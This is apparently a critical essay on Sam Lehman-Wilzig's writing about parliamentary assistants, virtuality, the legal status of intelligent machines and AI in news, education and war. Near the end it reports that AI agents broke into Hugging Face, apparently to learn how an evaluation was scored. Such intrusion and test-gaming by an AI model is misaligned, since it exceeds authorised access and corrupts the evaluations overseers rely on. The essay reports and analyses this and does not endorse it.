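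These studies are about parliamentary assistants, who stand in for legislators on social networks. The 2017 article describes how a post on an Israeli member's page is created. A 2019 article examines public perceptions of what the authors call "postwriting". "Silent Partners" (2020) deals with how assistants mediate between politicians and constituents. Sabag Ben-Porat's dissertation, completed in 2019, covered assistants in Israel, Germany and the United States, but public attitudes only in Israel.

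The comparison of the three countries, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, concerns the influence of the electoral system. Each member of the US House of Representatives is elected from one district. Germany elects some members from districts and others from party lists, while Israel uses only lists. An American assistant who replies to a local voter may therefore be helping to save the member's seat, whereas an Israeli assistant has no district to serve and more reason to cultivate the party's supporters across the country. On this reasoning, constituency service should matter most in the United States and least in Israel.

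Three countries are too few to separate the effect of the electoral system from the effects of other differences between them. For example, American representatives can employ far more staff than Israeli members can, so it may be hard to tell whether an assistant who doesn't answer messages lacks the time or an electoral reason to do so.

It also matters whether the assistant passes messages on to the member. A citizen whose complaint reaches the member has gained a channel, even if the member didn't write the reply, but if the assistant answers politely and the complaint goes no further, the page gives only an appearance of access. Lehman-Wilzig and Sabag Ben-Porat discussed the ethics of this mediated communication in a 2018 chapter.

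In 2020 they published a chapter on how parliamentarians used chatbots, programs that hold a conversation automatically, on social media and how the public perceived them. An Israeli case from the previous year shows why it matters who writes a chatbot's messages. In September 2019 Facebook briefly suspended the chatbot on Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's page for sending a message about Arab politicians that broke the company's rules on hate speech. Netanyahu blamed a campaign worker. The chapter came out more than two years before ChatGPT, when most political chatbots used answers that staff had written in advance and could check. Modern language models compose their own replies, so a voter may receive a message in a politician's name that no particular person wrote.

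### *Virtuality and Humanity*

In 2022 Lehman-Wilzig published *Virtuality and Humanity*, his first refereed academic book since *Wildfire* thirty years earlier. He had taught a master's course on virtuality at Bar-Ilan. He uses the word for human engagement with anything that is not physically present, including gods and fictional characters, which is broader than its usual sense of computer-generated worlds. According to its subtitle, the book is a history of "virtual practice" from prehistory to the twenty-first century. Its central claim is that people have always sought the virtual.

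The claim is a useful answer to people who treat life online as a break with human nature. Someone absorbed in a novel also ignores the room around them, and eighteenth-century critics worried about novel-readers much as parents now worry about screens. If Lehman-Wilzig is right, the interesting question about a digital world is how it differs from older kinds of virtuality. One clear difference is that a game or a chatbot, unlike a novel, changes with each of the user's actions, and other people may be present in it at the same time.

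The definition is so broad that it's hard to say what kind of thinking would fall outside it, since memory, planning and mathematics also deal with things that are not physically present. Religious believers may reject the comparison with fiction because they do not regard God as absent. And the more activities the term covers, the less surprising it is that every society has engaged in some of them.

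The book's central claim also shares a weakness with his cultural explanation of Israeli protest. A desire that people have always had cannot explain why they took up the novel in one century and the video game in another. Explaining that requires causes that change, such as prices, inventions and competition from other media, which are the subject of his life-cycle model.

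## Writing on artificial intelligence, from law to education and war

Lehman-Wilzig became interested in artificial intelligence through fiction, before he began his work on new media. His 1977 essay was about Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, who had both written about computers that turn on the people in charge of them. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) a computer joins a revolt against the authority that owns it, and in Clarke's *2001* (1968) the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew.

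In April 1979 Lehman-Wilzig gave a paper in Albany, New York, on the "computer/criminal", which treated this kind of machine as a legal problem. He presented it at an international symposium called "The Humanities in a Computerized World", according to Harris (2022) in *The History of AI Rights Research*. He then revised and expanded the paper for *Futures*.

### "Frankenstein Unbound"

"Frankenstein Unbound" examines "humanoid" criminality, meaning harm that an intelligent machine itself causes. Lehman-Wilzig first reviewed what such machines could do, or what theorists had proved they could do in principle. He then divided harmful behaviour by AI into four categories, with examples from cybernetic research and science fiction, and looked for existing legal rules that courts might extend to it. As Harris notes, he admitted that this was "jurisprudential speculation", to which the Anglo-Saxon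 legal tradition is generally averse.

McNally and Inayatullah, in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, quote much of his review of what the machines could do. He wrote that researchers had already built or proved possible machines that could explore their surroundings, recognise themselves, learn from their mistakes, reproduce, and repair themselves indefinitely. He also cited the computer scientist John Kemeny, who listed six marks of living things and concluded that AI machines had all of them. One of the six is a natural, non-artificial composition, a criterion that a machine meets only if it is interpreted very loosely.

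The list mixes working devices with mathematical proofs. Its source for self-recognition was W. Grey Walter, whose small wheeled robots reacted to their own lamps in a mirror, while John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines existed only on paper. Neither was close to a robot that could commit a crime, so the article makes more sense as a study of what the law should do if such machines are built than as evidence that they were near.

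Lehman-Wilzig took his legal rules from six areas: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, childhood and agency. Under product liability, a robot is a machine, and an injured person can sue its manufacturer, importer, seller, repairer or inspector. If courts treated the robot like a dangerous animal, who pays would change little, but he thought this was the most critical step because courts would then be attributing something like consciousness to a machine. After that, he expected the robot's progress towards the "higher" categories to be "inexorable".

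The law's treatment of animals is a reason to doubt this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes how courts have acknowledged animals' intelligence but refused them legal personhood, reasoning that rights presuppose duties. Critics reply that infants and people in a coma have rights without duties, but efforts to give animals some degree of personhood have had little success. Lehman-Wilzig could answer that a machine's abilities grow while an ox's stay the same. But then the growing abilities would move the law from one category to the next, and the first step would matter less than he thought.

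He was most confident about agency, the law on people who act for others, which he called "already tailor-made" for the humanoid. An agent doesn't need full legal capacity. According to the textbooks he used, a slave, a child or an insane person could act for someone else, and nobody had to show that the agent had formally accepted the job. All of those agents were human, however, and lawyers have not generally extended the rule to machines. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under common law, although some scholars have proposed calling them "constructive agents". It also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency stops being useful just where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Still, the comparison has lasted well as a way of thinking about the problem, and the paper itself uses agency law to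 analyse AI systems.

Hardly anyone built on the article for 25 years, and Harris counted only seven citations before 2007. One was in a 1988 paper in the same journal by McNally and Inayatullah, planners at the Hawaii Judiciary, who used Lehman-Wilzig's legal categories to argue that robots would probably have rights within 25 to 50 years. Lehman-Wilzig had barely discussed rights, though he asked in a note whether shooting a humanoid would be murder.

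When Harris checked Google Scholar, the article had 78 citations, while a 1992 essay by the law professor Lawrence Solum on whether an AI could become a legal person had 628. Solum did not cite Lehman-Wilzig. Harris suggests that the difference may be because Solum worked in a law faculty and published in a law review, which seems likely.

In *The Real Long-Term Threat to Israel (and Humanity)* and *Israel's Real Long-Term Threat (Not What You Think)*, two versions of the same column, Lehman-Wilzig calls the article the first ever academic article on the legal aspects of AI. As worded, this is wrong. Karl Milde asked in a patent journal in 1969 whether a computer could be an author or an inventor, and in 1970 Bruce Buchanan and Thomas Headrick published an article on AI and legal reasoning in the *Stanford Law Review*. McNally and Inayatullah cite two more from 1977, one by Anthony D'Amato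 on whether computers should replace judges and one by L. Thorne McCarty on TAXMAN, a program that reasoned about tax law. Lehman-Wilzig himself had cited writers who had already applied product liability to computers.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam mentioned the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, but only briefly. Harris puts "Frankenstein Unbound" first among articles that considered the legal personhood or rights of artificial entities in some depth, and thinks its use of precedents on animals, slaves and children was new.

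### "Past Imperfect"

In December 2006, 25 years after the article appeared, Lehman-Wilzig lectured on the law of "transbemans" at a colloquium in Florida of the Terasem Movement, which the lawyer Martine Rothblatt founded. "Transbemans" is Terasem's word for beings between human and machine, such as a mind run on a computer. He asked what rights such beings should have, whereas in 1981 he had mainly asked when they should be held responsible for the harm they do. He published the lecture as "Past Imperfect" (Lehman-Wilzig, 2007).

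Lehman-Wilzig assumed that the powers of intelligent machines would grow gradually, so they would only partly resemble people for a long time. He thought ancient and medieval law was useful because it had many grades between a person and a thing.

| Category | Older law, in his account | What he took from it for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | An owner had to supervise a goring ox much more closely than a docile sheep | The law can credit a being with consciousness but not with free choice |
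| Slaves | In Jewish law masters did not answer for harm their slaves did, because slaves understood the consequences; Roman law accepted this for crimes but not for civil claims | A being can be property and still have a mind of its own |
| Adults with diminished capacity | People with a mental deficiency or disease lost some rights but not all | The law could regard a machine as fully human without giving it equal rights, if there were an objective reason |
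| Children | Medieval Europe treated children as little adults; later law protected them by reducing their autonomy | Too many rights too soon may harm the being that gets them |
| Servants and agents | An employer tells a butler how to do the work, but a passenger tells a pilot only where to go | Machines may turn from servants into agents as they make more decisions |

Lehman-Wilzig calls the criterion behind these grades "metaphysical". The ancients could see that a slave's body was no different from a master's, so they must have ranked people by supposed intellectual or moral differences. This matters for machines because he also expected the physical difference between humans and machines to fade, as computer chips were made of biological material and people connected their brains to computers. If legal status never depended on the body, the lack of a human body is a poor reason to deny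 a machine rights.

His historical comparison has a serious flaw. Ancient beliefs about the inferiority of slaves were false and suited the slaves' owners. Slaves always had human minds, which the law only had to recognise, but we do not know whether a machine has a mind. His inference from the ox is also weak. He reasons that lawmakers must have thought animals conscious because they required people to supervise them. But biblical law also makes people pay for damage caused by an uncovered pit or a spreading fire, so making people responsible for something does not imply that lawmakers thought it conscious.

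The lecture then discusses who grants rights. Oppressed people have usually had to fight for theirs, as robots do in most science fiction. Lehman-Wilzig saw another possibility in a Spanish proposal to give great apes certain "human rights", which humans were promoting on the apes' behalf. He thought that if people granted rights to machines in the same way, the robot uprising of fiction might never happen.

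He also saw a danger in his own scheme. If the law grades rights by intelligence or self-consciousness, a being that surpasses humans can demand more rights than humans have, or argue that humans deserve fewer. I think this is the most valuable point in the lecture, because it applies to any theory that bases legal status on mental ability. A legislature could avoid the danger by setting a threshold above which everyone has the same rights, much as adults do now regardless of intelligence, but Lehman-Wilzig does not consider this option.

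He proposed a policy of patience instead. Lehman-Wilzig said that rules in Jewish and English law grow out of what people already do, while Roman and continental European lawmakers imposed them from above, though he admitted that this contrast is a little simplistic. He preferred the first approach for transbemans, because legislating before the public had got used to them would probably cause a backlash. He was optimistic about the public, because people readily see humanity in machines, as they did in Sony's robot dog AIBO.

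Gemignani (1984), a mathematician with a law degree, had been much less comfortable with law that follows events. *Laying Down The Law To Robots* pointed out that courts and legislatures usually react only after a controversy has begun, and doubted that this could prevent an eventual disaster. Waiting is reasonable for questions such as whether a household robot can own property, but dangerous if the first serious case could kill many people.

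Lehman-Wilzig's trust in public habit also conflicts with his own view that sentience should determine a being's basic rights. People's affection for a toy dog is no evidence that it feels anything. If the law simply follows their behaviour, a machine's rights may depend more on how it appears than on whether it is sentient, and companies can influence how it appears. *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026) reports on an essay in which Mustafa Suleyman accuses Anthropic of training its model Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights. Suleyman fears this could make AI impossible to control.

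In 2019 Lehman-Wilzig returned to liability for autonomous AI in a paper he gave in Tilburg, the Netherlands. His list *Future Technology & Society* includes neither that paper nor "Past Imperfect", which may be why Harris thought the 1981 article was Lehman-Wilzig's only one on the subject.

### News and education

His later writing on AI consists mostly of newspaper columns, which are shorter and more confident than his academic work. In *A.I. (Dis)Information*, apparently from June 2023, he predicts that a flood of AI-generated falsehoods will help serious newspapers. He expects that ordinary readers, unable to tell real reports from fake ones, will turn to publishers who check their sources and disclose what a machine wrote. In his life-cycle model, verification would be the newspaper's next form of self-defence.

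The prediction depends on readers knowing which publishers do the checking. Someone who cannot recognise a false report may not recognise a careful newspaper either, and may come to distrust all publishers. The column's explanation of AI "hallucinations" is also incomplete. Lehman-Wilzig blames them on false statements in the texts that programs learn from, but a language model can also invent a fact or a reference when those texts are accurate, because it produces plausible sequences of words.

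The column that contains his priority claim is gloomier. He probably wrote it in the second half of 2025, since it describes an experiment released that June. Lehman-Wilzig argues that the real long-term threat to Israel is students who let AI do their thinking. He compares them to people who send a robot to the gym to lift weights for them. An economy that depends on brainpower would suffer most, so he wants teachers and employers to test critical and creative thinking instead of memory.

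The experiment, which he doesn't name, is almost certainly "Your Brain on ChatGPT" by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 people from universities in the Boston area to write short essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and the rest used neither. Connectivity, which measures how activity in different parts of the brain is related, was strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT users. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

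Lehman-Wilzig reports the order of the groups correctly but exaggerates the rest. In one version of the column, he writes that more brain connections "were added" in the unaided group, which suggests that those students grew new ones. The electrodes only recorded activity during the task, and one would expect less activity when a machine does part of the work. He also says the unaided writers could remember "almost everything", but quoting a sentence is much easier than that.

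Three sessions also cannot show that students lose the ability to think. Kosmyna and colleagues held a fourth, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and showed weaker brain connectivity than practised unaided writers, but each group had only nine people.

Lehman-Wilzig's gym comparison also covers only one way of using AI. It applies to a student who hands in an essay written by AI, but not to one who asks AI to explain a proof and then tries the next proof alone.

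His conclusion that Israel would fall behind holds only if its students rely on AI more than others do, or if its economy suffers more from the same loss of learning. If students everywhere rely on AI, they may all learn less without any country losing its place. He concedes in passing that other countries may "dumb down" their workforces too, but gives no evidence that Israel would do worse.

### Military AI

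In *The Israel-Iran War*, written during the 2026 war, Lehman-Wilzig gives two warnings about AI in combat. The moral one is that armies may let machines decide whom to kill, and that a machine could mistake civilians for fighters or use too much force. His example is an American missile that hit a girls' school in Iran, but he gives no evidence that AI chose the target.

Lehman-Wilzig warns that AI could erode Israel's advantage over its enemies, which depends on highly trained soldiers and creative intelligence work. A poorer country would find it easier to buy or adapt an AI program than to train an army of that quality. Once such programs are as common as rifles, he expects AI to become an "equalizer", as he believes drones have been for Ukraine against Russia.

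His account of the American side is mostly right but incomplete. He reports that American forces probably used Claude to process intelligence, select targets and run simulations. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* confirms the first use, describing how Claude turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. It also describes a human officer reviewing the system's recommendations before a strike. Lehman-Wilzig presents Anthropic's dispute with the US government as one over illegal uses such as the surveillance of citizens. He omits that the company had also refused to let the military use its AI in fully autonomous weapons, the danger his column is about.

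He is also too selective about who opposes international rules. He names only China as unwilling to accept formal constraints, but The Wire's *How AI Powered Weapons Are Engendering War and Erasing Accountability* reports that the United States and Israel also reject proposed rules on autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons can strike precisely. The column also omits Israel's own record. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to the organisation's research on automated tools, some of them using AI, that Israel has used in Gaza, and on the risks they pose to civilians.

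The equalizer argument is partly convincing. Cheap technology can hurt an advanced army, and JISS, an Israeli national security think tank, describes how small, improvised drones disrupted Israel's defences on 7 October 2023 and helped the ground invasion. But JISS also finds that mature operational capability in Ukraine lags behind the ambition for autonomous warfare, and it attributes progress to thousands of small experiments in the field. An army that simply buys a program would not get that experience. Russia also has drones, so Ukraine's drones have not cancelled Russia's advantages as completely as Lehman-Wilzig suggests.

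His wish for rules on military AI is hard to reconcile with the patience he recommended in 2006. He regrets that governments have not agreed on limits before an arms race begins, but such an agreement would put law ahead of practice. I think he is right to want this for weapons, but then his earlier advice cannot apply to all AI. In both the lecture and the column, he quotes the *Hamlet* line about an engineer "hoist with his own petard".

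### Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind

Lehman-Wilzig supports his dismissal of an AI takeover with one sentence in the column about students, in which he puts the chances of AI becoming truly "conscious", with its own "drive" and self-interest, at "close to zero". He offers no argument for this estimate, and people who build AI disagree about whether it could become conscious. Yildirim notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is open to the idea.

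Even if Lehman-Wilzig is right about consciousness, the conclusion does not follow. A chess program feels nothing, as far as anyone knows, but it reliably works towards winning. An AI system with a badly chosen goal and enough access could cause harm in the same way, without caring about itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored. Those agents did something harmful in pursuit of a goal, whether or not they were conscious. Lehman-Wilzig's own warning about weapons that misidentify civilians doesn't depend on consciousness either.

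He had been more careful in "Past Imperfect", where he treated consciousness and volition as separate legal thresholds. The column lumps both together with self-interest, so doubt about any one of them seems to rule out all three.

His recent view reverses what he expected in 1981, when he cited claims that machines already acted with purpose and could even pass for living things. It is still consistent with his legal argument, which concerns what courts could do if machines reached certain levels of ability. Product liability, for example, applies even to a machine with no mind. He has changed his forecast much more than his legal argument, and has not explained why.

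One version of the column makes an exception for AI built from biological materials, such as DNA. This seems to conflict with his 2006 claim that the body was never the real criterion. The two views are compatible if only living material can produce consciousness, because consciousness would still determine a being's status, and its material would matter only because it made consciousness possible. But that theory of mind is disputed, and he would need to defend it before ruling out a conscious machine made of silicon.
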